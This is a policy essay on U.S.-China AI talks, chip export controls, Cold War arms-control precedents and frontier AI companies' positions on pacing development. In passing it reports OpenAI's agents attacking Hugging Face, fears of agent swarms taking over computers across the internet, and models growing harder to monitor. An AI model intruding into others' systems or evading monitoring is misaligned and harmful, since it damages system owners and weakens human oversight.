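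American policy on chips has been more consistent. On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the best chip China may still buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a license and which Bessent called a second-tier chip. Washington also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the summit.

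The Pentagon is expanding its use of AI. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up the armed forces' AI and drones. This doesn't contradict a promise to keep humans involved, but the promise will have to cover much more military use of AI.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders talk about AI mostly in terms of cooperation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* compares this with Trump's speech on the same day and finds that the two leaders disagree on how to govern the technology, since Xi spoke of preventing risks together and Trump warned against regulation.

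Beijing objects to rules that other countries write without it. Asked about the nine-country pact on November 16, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China took the same position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2025 it proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. It is also setting up talks with American allies. 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reports that China and Australia agreed in November to a dialogue on the safety, governance and use of AI.

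Before the next Trump-Xi meeting, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards for criticizing new Chinese regulations after years of imposing its own export controls and sanctions, according to Sky News Arabia. The regulations could let China seize the assets of companies that comply with American export controls.

China regulates AI at home. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots and similar services could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A government-backed safety framework, revised that month, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but the framework is non-binding guidance.

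These rules go further than anything in the voluntary White House accord, but they mainly govern what a service tells the public. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a model that did AI research inside the company. They don't cap training compute either. A Chinese official can therefore sincerely support AI safety, and point to binding law, without having accepted any limit on how capable Chinese models become.

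China also has less to lose than the United States from supporting joint governance. Because it trails by about seven months, it gains from sharing safety methods, having a say in decisions and any rule that slows the leader. General statements in favor of control are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would give up, though what Xi says shouldn't be dismissed, since China would suffer from an AI catastrophe too.

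### From Geneva to the September summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. This is still the most specific position on AI that the two countries have stated together, but it covers only one decision, which neither government wanted to delegate to AI.

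Under Trump, AI became part of the trade talks. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, including the danger from non-state actors. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a session on September 20, during the eighth round of trade negotiations in New York. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to agree on the major risks, such as runaway agents and non-state hackers.

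China's commerce ministry called the session the countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement has some advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and can both reach their presidents. But neither runs his country's military or an AI safety institute, and a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could now hold up talks on AI. Several measures in the two countries' trade truce expire on January 10, 2027.

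After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes both:

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
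| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second commitment | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' texts match closely enough that officials must have negotiated the wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter in a treaty, where the name of the technology decides what the limits apply to.

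Neither passage defines an "incident", which is a more practical problem. An OpenAI agent that broke into a Chinese ministry would surely count. It is less clear whether China would have to warn anyone if criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. The passages also don't require a report or set a deadline for one.

### The exchange due in November

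On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet, and China's foreign ministry referred him to the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. Bessent described an agenda in more detail in a speech on November 10. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

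Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19 as one item on a long agenda. The dialogue between officials was supposed to follow. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported without naming a source that the two sides had confirmed a session for November 27. Whether officials met that day remains unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. They are expected to discuss AI regulation, among other subjects, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German site for investors.

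### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Bessent described the newest commitment in a CNBC interview, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he reworded it, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Those two versions differ greatly. Taken literally, the first would cover a drone choosing between two routes, while the second could allow a general to approve an operation and leave AI to pick every target in it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises a similar question about whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

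According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the commitment. In China's published account, Xi calls in general terms for AI to stay under human control, but the account names no limits on military systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

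Until China confirms the wording, nobody can say what it has promised, and no published text prohibits a Chinese commander from letting a machine choose targets. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree in private on things that their staffs write down later.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders in a war would come to rely on AI recommendations. American commanders facing a faster opponent would be tempted to do the same.

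### Why none of this is arms control

The four commitments differ in what they restrict and in whether anyone can check them:

| Commitment | Written by both governments? | What it restricts | Published means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | One use of AI, in principle | None |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Yes | Nothing | Not needed |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Nothing | Not needed |
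| Humans in major military decisions, 2026 | No | Some uses of AI, if China confirms it | None |

The two commitments on human control come closest to arms control because they concern how armed forces use AI. They could become a narrow form of it if the governments defined the terms and had some way to verify compliance. For now, they are shared opinions about what armed forces should do. None of the four commitments would require OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop training any model.

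A limit on training faces a more basic obstacle than missing details, because it would either end the American lead or preserve it. If the two countries capped all models at the level of today's best American ones, Chinese developers would catch up, which contradicts "We must stay ahead." A cap that preserved the lead would have to set a lower ceiling for China, and Beijing would see it as the nuclear treaty's division into haves and have-nots, this time with China among the have-nots.

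China's conduct on nuclear weapons suggests that it would refuse an agreement to limit frontier AI. Since his first term, Trump has wanted a three-way treaty with Russia and China to reduce nuclear arms, and China has consistently rejected it, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. On November 19 the three presidents signed a declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and the declaration did not mention arms-reduction talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) dismisses the nuclear pledge as recycled from Reagan and Gorbachev.

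An equal cap on AI should appeal to China more than nuclear cuts do, because it would let China, the weaker side, catch up. Washington would be harder to persuade, since it would have to believe that continuing to race is more dangerous than China reaching parity.

### What the Cold War precedents show

Supporters of the dialogue hope that small steps will lead to larger ones, as they seemed to between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, on August 5. That sequence gives the hope some support, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, so the hotline can't have started those talks. More likely, the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments into finishing work that had stalled. They did not limit the size of their arsenals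 until 1972.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a better model for AI, because it dealt with accidents between forces that met constantly. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days. Under the agreement, which the two countries signed in 1972, captains promised to do certain things and avoid others:

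- They would keep clear of the other side's formations.
- They would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships.
- They would use agreed signals to show what they were about to do.
- They would give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships.

Officers from the two navies met every year to go over complaints. The agreement never limited the number of ships, and it didn't lead to the treaties that limited missiles. American and Soviet leaders signed the first of those treaties one day after the naval agreement, but talks on it had begun in 1969, two years before the talks on naval incidents. Both agreements resulted from the same improvement in relations.

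The Cold War record suggests that measures such as hotlines can reduce accidents and can develop alongside arms control when leaders want both. It doesn't show that hotlines make leaders want limits. The superpowers limited their missiles when their forces were roughly equal and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Neither condition holds for AI now, since one side is ahead and wants to stay ahead, and satellites can't show what a chip is computing.

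The U.S.-China record is more discouraging. In 1998 the two countries' defense departments agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In August 2022 China canceled the maritime talks to protest the U.S. House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Moscow and Washington mostly kept their naval meetings going through bad periods, but Beijing has called off talks when relations soured, which is when they are most useful.

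More than a quarter century of maritime talks hasn't led to any limit on either country's navy. An AI dialogue could achieve more if both governments fear AI more than they ever feared collisions at sea, but the fact that they are holding one is not evidence that they do.

The naval agreement suggests a useful next step. It named specific acts, and a captain could usually see at once whether the other ship had committed one. An AI version might require each government to tell the other within a day if it learns that a developer's AI agents have entered the other country's computer systems, and to say what it is doing to stop them. Computer intrusions are harder to attribute than collisions. Both governments also spy on each other through networks, so they would probably exempt their intelligence services, and an accident could then look like spying. Even so, this requirement would give the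 September channel a specific use.

### Chip controls as leverage

American export controls could help a negotiation or spoil it. China's greatest shortage is computing power, so Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits and inspections. The two governments have traded such controls before. In the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended restrictions on rare earths, and the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

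Controls only work as leverage, though, if China believes it can get them lifted. Nothing in the public record suggests that Washington has offered to relax chip controls in return for restraint on AI. Bessent treats controls as part of the race and safety talks as separate from it. The interim rule of November 16 makes them look less separate. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which leads the safety dialogue with China, therefore helped draft new restrictions on China in the week of the summit.

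Chinese officials could easily see the two as one policy, and an American proposal to register every advanced chip as another way to enforce the export controls.

The rule on rented chips may do more lasting damage. Several treaty proposals would reward members with remote access to monitored computing power, which is safer than giving them chips. In November, Washington showed that it can cut off remote access too. China would therefore have reason to insist on chips inside its own borders, which it could keep using if the agreement failed. American officials worry most about chips held there.

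The leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he's right about the gap, American chips will remain a strong incentive for some time. But the low orders suggest that Beijing already prefers weaker hardware to relying on licenses that Washington can revoke. Each new restriction strengthens that preference. If China made its own advanced chips, it would have less to gain from a deal, and inspectors could enter its chip factories only with its permission.

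The best argument for export controls is that China negotiates when it is under pressure. Without them, Chinese developers might already have closed the gap, and Beijing would have little reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips it could simply buy. That may be true, but it only supports keeping the controls until a deal is offered and then making their easing part of the deal. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, China can't get them eased by making concessions.

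Beijing is also building leverage. In late November it announced export controls on certain robots, their key parts and related software, starting on December 29. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* cites a Reuters report that restrictions on selected AI and biotechnology products will follow. Washington already complains that China hasn't kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths. Controls on both sides give the two governments something to exchange, but they could easily spend the coming summits negotiating over rare earths and tariffs without getting to AI.

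### Distillation

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. U.S. officials see this as a way around the chip controls, since copying an ability takes much less computing power than developing it.

The accusations of distillation make an agreement harder to negotiate. They persuade Americans that China would cheat, because its companies already take what they can't buy, and they persuade Beijing that Washington will object to Chinese success however it comes about. Developers everywhere train models on the outputs of other models to some extent, and Chinese companies publish weights that American companies are free to learn from. Breaking a company's terms of service is also very different from breaking a treaty, so distillation is weaker evidence of whether the Chinese government would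 honor an agreement than American critics suggest.

The dispute still suggests how a quarrel over compliance might go. Most of the evidence would be in the private records of American companies that compete with the ones they accuse. These records might show which questions were sent from which accounts and who seemed to be behind them. The companies can't publish everything without revealing customers' data and their own detection methods, and China has no reason to take their word. An accusation of secret training would raise the same difficulty, with far more at stake.

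The two governments may be able to strike a small bargain, since China wants access to computing power and the United States wants Chinese companies to stop copying its models through distillation. Beijing could agree to investigate named cases of distillation, and Washington could license specified amounts of computing power in return. The checks that catch distillation, such as verifying customers' identities and watching for coordinated accounts, also help catch terrorists seeking a model's help with a weapon. The bargain would not be arms control, because neither country would have to slow its AI development. But each government would have to show the other some evidence of what its companies were doing, and as far as the public record shows, they have not yet done that in any of their AI talks.

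## Which companies support an international agreement

The companies hold most of that evidence, and any limit the two governments agreed on would bind them first. Several have called for slower development or for cooperation with China, but a company can want either without wanting a treaty. Four questions help to separate their positions:

1. Does the company back talks between governments?
2. Does it back shared safety standards, or pacing?
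3. Does it back binding international limits on what developers may build?
4. Would it accept limits on itself now, before foreign rivals do?

A company can accept limits on frontier AI at home and still distrust any deal with China. A published policy commits a company more than a social media post by its chief executive does, and an employee's signature commits only the employee.

### The July letter

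On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

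The letter asks for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signers didn't propose a threshold for slowing down or say who would enforce it, and they didn't mention China, though nobody could slow the whole frontier without China. The U.S. government could grant the request by funding research on verification while every company kept training as fast as before.

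The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who doubts the first claim can still accept the third, because the tools for slowing down would take years to build, and little would be lost by building them if the danger turned out to be distant. IFP wants the U.S. government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to check them.

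The signers included Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so almost a quarter of those signers signed anonymously. The total later passed 1,300.

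OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman told reporters on July 29 that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, Axios reported. OpenAI's endorsement is a little less impressive because the company helped word the request. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, but that doesn't show whether either company supports the letter.

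The letter therefore answers the first question for Anthropic and OpenAI, and part of the second. It leaves the other two open.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published more on an international agreement than its rivals, and its position changed over 2026. In May, its *2028* (2026) argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be roughly two to four times the present gap. The company supported safety talks with Chinese experts but expected them to go best while the United States had a large lead.

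In June, the Anthropic Institute's "When AI builds itself" said the company would expect to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules on American developers, modeled on aviation safety. Outsiders would test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

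Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. To get the chips, China would have to change how it governs its own people, a much bigger demand than a cap on training. Its current leaders would hardly see this as an offer. Amodei also wrote that the strongest systems may one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and require more aggressive measures, but he didn't say which.

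By September Amodei had become more worried, he wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", because AI was speeding up AI development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

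Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) describes the last step as limiting military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. A limit on self-improvement would be real arms control because it would restrict the work that Anthropic and its rivals most want to speed up. Amodei told CBS News that an agreed limit on the speed of progress would matter most in the long run. He called China's possible refusal the "hardest dilemma".

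In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the incident channel with Beijing and asked for more cooperation, but he spent most of the essay on five principles for Congress. For the fifth, on pacing, he considered two designs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Congress could limit the computing power that companies use for making AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or use models above a certain ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second and would let a regulator set the thresholds.

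That may be the better rule for one country, since it targets the danger directly, but it would be harder to extend to China. Two rival governments could argue for years about whether a safeguard is good enough, whereas foreign inspectors can count chips and operations.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he means an American pause or any pause. One of Amodei's reasons, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, would largely disappear if China verifiably stopped too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain. Thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a joint pause, which seems the natural reading.

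### Embedded evaluators

Companies have adopted embedded evaluators faster than any other part of Amodei's plan. These outsiders, such as METR staff, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman called the idea "great" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic.

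Both companies have since let evaluators in. Thezvi thinks the access falls short of the promise, because even a well-meaning company has valuable secrets to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator who catches a company breaking a voluntary promise has no such power behind them.

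A law could fix Karpf's problem, but a treaty would worsen the one that thezvi raises. If American companies hold things back from American evaluators they invited in, they would hold back far more from inspectors who answer partly to Beijing, and Chinese companies would be just as wary of METR. Still, negotiators will need to know how much an evaluator must see to detect a broken promise, and the practice could show them.

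### Chip controls and cooperation with China

Critics see a contradiction in asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to deny it chips. In November, Amodei proposed stopping shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centers, InfoCom reports. He also endorsed three bills, which The Business Times describes in *‘Beyond our control’*. Together they would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment for China, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months. Lawmakers were trying to add them to a defense bill that had to pass before the end of the year.

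OpenAI also backs all three bills, though its support gets much less attention. The argument that supporting chip controls discredits Anthropic's talk of cooperation would apply equally to OpenAI.

Anthropic replies that America's lead makes caution possible. In May, it argued that if Chinese companies were level with American ones, companies in both countries would rush out products and both governments would hesitate to regulate. In September, Amodei called for keeping the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies room to slow down. Anthropic also expects a stronger America to get better terms from Beijing.

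The first half of this reply is coherent, because a developer with a year to spare can do more testing than one with a month. The second half is doubtful. The Cold War missile limits came when the two sides were roughly equal, and China, as the weaker side, has refused nuclear arms talks. A country that is far behind may also decide that the talks are meant to preserve the other side's lead.

In his November essay, Amodei asked for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Taken literally, that rules out the most obvious trade, access to chips in return for verified limits. He may be stating an opening position, and only governments could make that trade anyway. But following his advice would leave American negotiators without their best offer. The bill on tracking chips doesn't create this conflict, because an agreement would need similar tracking.

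Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make the United States comfortable slowing down. They wanted stricter controls to secure such a lead, but none had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models remain months behind in evaluations, yet people keep finding new reasons to fear that China is about to win, from its electricity supply to its ambitious government plans. If she is right, American companies will never feel safe enough to slow down, however far ahead they get.

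ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that American companies may already have more room to slow down than they think. Chinese companies save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that American companies have already shown to work, and training on similar data. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change.

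This argument is about an uncertain future, and a developer that holds back a finished model can still use it to build the next one. Limits on compute or on automated research would slow development more and, according to the article, would use up part of the American lead. But if the argument is even roughly right, American companies can accept more restraint at home before they need China to sign an agreement.

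Commentators in China have treated Anthropic's proposals as self-interested. Fudan University's analysis of the June essay observes that they overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The objection to being excluded suggests that Beijing might be willing to help write the rules, though a newspaper's editorial line is only a rough guide to what Beijing would sign.

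### OpenAI and a limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They go further than Amodei in one respect, by proposing a limit on AI ability itself: "There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." They argue that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

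Their second principle would require developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

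perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives the two tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so an upper limit on intelligence would mean setting a minimum perplexity.

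The measure is useful because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve and that developers can calculate for any text. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, which gives competitors a hint of how fast the company is advancing.

Comparing companies is harder because, as Pachocki has admitted, each calculates perplexity in its own way. Suppose two models each give a 100-character passage a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. The first model splits the passage into 25 tokens, which makes its perplexity 2⁴, or 16. The second splits it into 20 longer tokens and gets 2⁵, or 32, so it looks twice as uncertain only because it splits the text differently.

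Companies could fix that by measuring uncertainty per character. They would also have to use the same test passages and keep them secret, since a model that has seen a passage in training predicts it too well.

Post-training is a more serious problem for the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is the skill that pre-training develops. But the leading companies now seem to use most of their computing for post-training, which can make a model much better at research or hacking without improving that skill. A company could keep its model's perplexity above the limit and still build the system that the limit was meant to prevent. OpenAI presumably wants other tests alongside perplexity partly for that reason, but the limit would then depend heavily on those tests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*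 that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

OpenAI's essay gives no numbers for the limits and doesn't explain how to convert a perplexity into "how smart relative to people". It also doesn't say who would enforce the rules or what penalty a company would face for breaking them. UA.News considers this the main difference between the essay and the position of Amodei, who wants Congress to give an authority the power to stop a model.

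Altman and Brockman don't mention China either. They write that developers must go on competing "commercially and nationally" while they work out common standards, but also that standards must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. That argument applies to DeepSeek as much as to Anthropic, because a limit on superintelligence that bound only American companies would create the disadvantage they want to avoid. Their reasoning supports an international limit, but they don't ask for one.

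Altman may want an international agreement. When Trump rejected a slowdown in September, Altman hinted that a deal could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto. That remark was aimed at Trump, but as company policy, OpenAI backs shared standards and has endorsed work on an international way to slow down. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, though outsiders would have no way to tell when OpenAI had to keep that promise.

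### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The heads of other companies have mostly reacted to Amodei, and only briefly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a version of Amodei's September proposal. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) describes Hassabis as more cautious about it than Altman or Musk. Hassabis's support shows that he favors pacing, but it doesn't commit Google, which would have to answer to its shareholders for any delay.

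In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, publicly expressed alarm after reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. UA.News quotes him as saying that people must never accept handing society over to AI. The two men may not disagree, since someone can hold Wang's view and still think each company should look after its own safety. Wang also co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which argued in 2025 that a voluntary pause would fail.

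Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call on September 12, but his record is a reason not to read too much into it. Goertzel recalls that a book on superintelligence alarmed Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build such AI himself.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down, UA.News reports. Huang could be right, but he has the most obvious financial reason of any of the executives to oppose a limit on compute. Nvidia sells chips to most of the other companies, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders, and two of the three export bills directly target its products.

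All four companies signed the White House accord in September, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord commits them to outside checks but doesn't limit what they build.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral didn't sign the accord, but they were among the 16 companies that had earlier signed the broader Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set its own thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. The commitments are voluntary, and each company judges its own compliance. They count as support for shared standards, but they are more than two years old and don't show what these companies think of an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

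One of the 16 signatories, Zhipu, was Chinese. Its signature shows that a leading Chinese developer can join an international safety promise alongside American competitors. Zhipu has kept building since then, and *ModelTalk* describes Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". The July letter is not evidence of Chinese opinion, because it was addressed to the U.S. government.

Much of what American readers hear about Chinese companies comes from their competitors. Anthropic, for example, noted in a May paper that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and that executives at several top Chinese companies name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. The lack of published results suggests that Chinese developers would have more to change under shared standards than American ones. The chip shortage suggests that looser chip controls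 might persuade them to support an agreement. A treaty that also capped training could suit DeepSeek or Moonshot quite well, since they can't train at the largest American scale anyway. But a Chinese company would probably not campaign for a treaty before its government had taken a position.

The table applies the four questions to each company. A dash means the statements described here don't answer the question, not that the company is opposed.

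| Company | Talks between governments | Shared standards or pacing | Binding international limits | Limits on itself now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: company, July; Amodei, November | Yes: company, July; Amodei, September and November | Partly: Amodei, September, on self-improvement and military biology | Yes: short delays and evaluators; Amodei also wants a U.S. law |
| OpenAI | Yes: endorsed an international effort, July | Yes: company, July; Altman and Brockman, November | Implied by the November essay, but not requested | Partly: its own pauses, and evaluators |
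| Google DeepMind | — | Yes, cautiously: Hassabis, September | — | Outside checks: company, September |
| Meta | — | Sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown: Zuckerberg, September | — | Outside checks: company, September |
| xAI | — | Yes: Musk, September | — | Outside checks: company, September |
| Nvidia | — | Opposes a slowdown: Huang | — | Outside checks: company, September |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | — | Voluntary standards: companies, May 2024 | — | Own risk thresholds: companies, May 2024 |
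| Zhipu | — | Voluntary standards: company, May 2024 | — | Own risk thresholds: company, May 2024 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic comes closest to supporting an international agreement, but it supports limits on only a few things, and only under conditions it doubts China will meet.

### Are they sincere?

The oldest accusation against Anthropic is regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of seeking such rules by spreading fear. Critics had more to cite in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state law. In November,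 Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed.

Others point to the companies' financial interests. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slowdown would suit the leading companies, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit. Karpf notes that Amodei's worries led him to write his September essay but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Some readers took the essay as marketing for the listing.

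That explanation fits the September essay better than the November one, which Amodei published after Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from investors. But a listed company still has an interest in its share price.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture theory for a different reason. He says capture normally happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI rules is public and most people are wary of the industry. Business loses influence as voters start to care about an issue. But his argument is about how much power the companies have, and they might try to capture their regulator even if they lack the power to succeed.

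The scope of the rules is better evidence of whether Amodei is trying to keep out small rivals. A company with that aim would want expensive rules for everyone, but he wants his to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which means Anthropic and a handful of large competitors. He hasn't said how close to the frontier a company must be for the rules to apply. If a regulator set the threshold low enough to include startups and developers of open-weight models, the critics would have a much stronger case.

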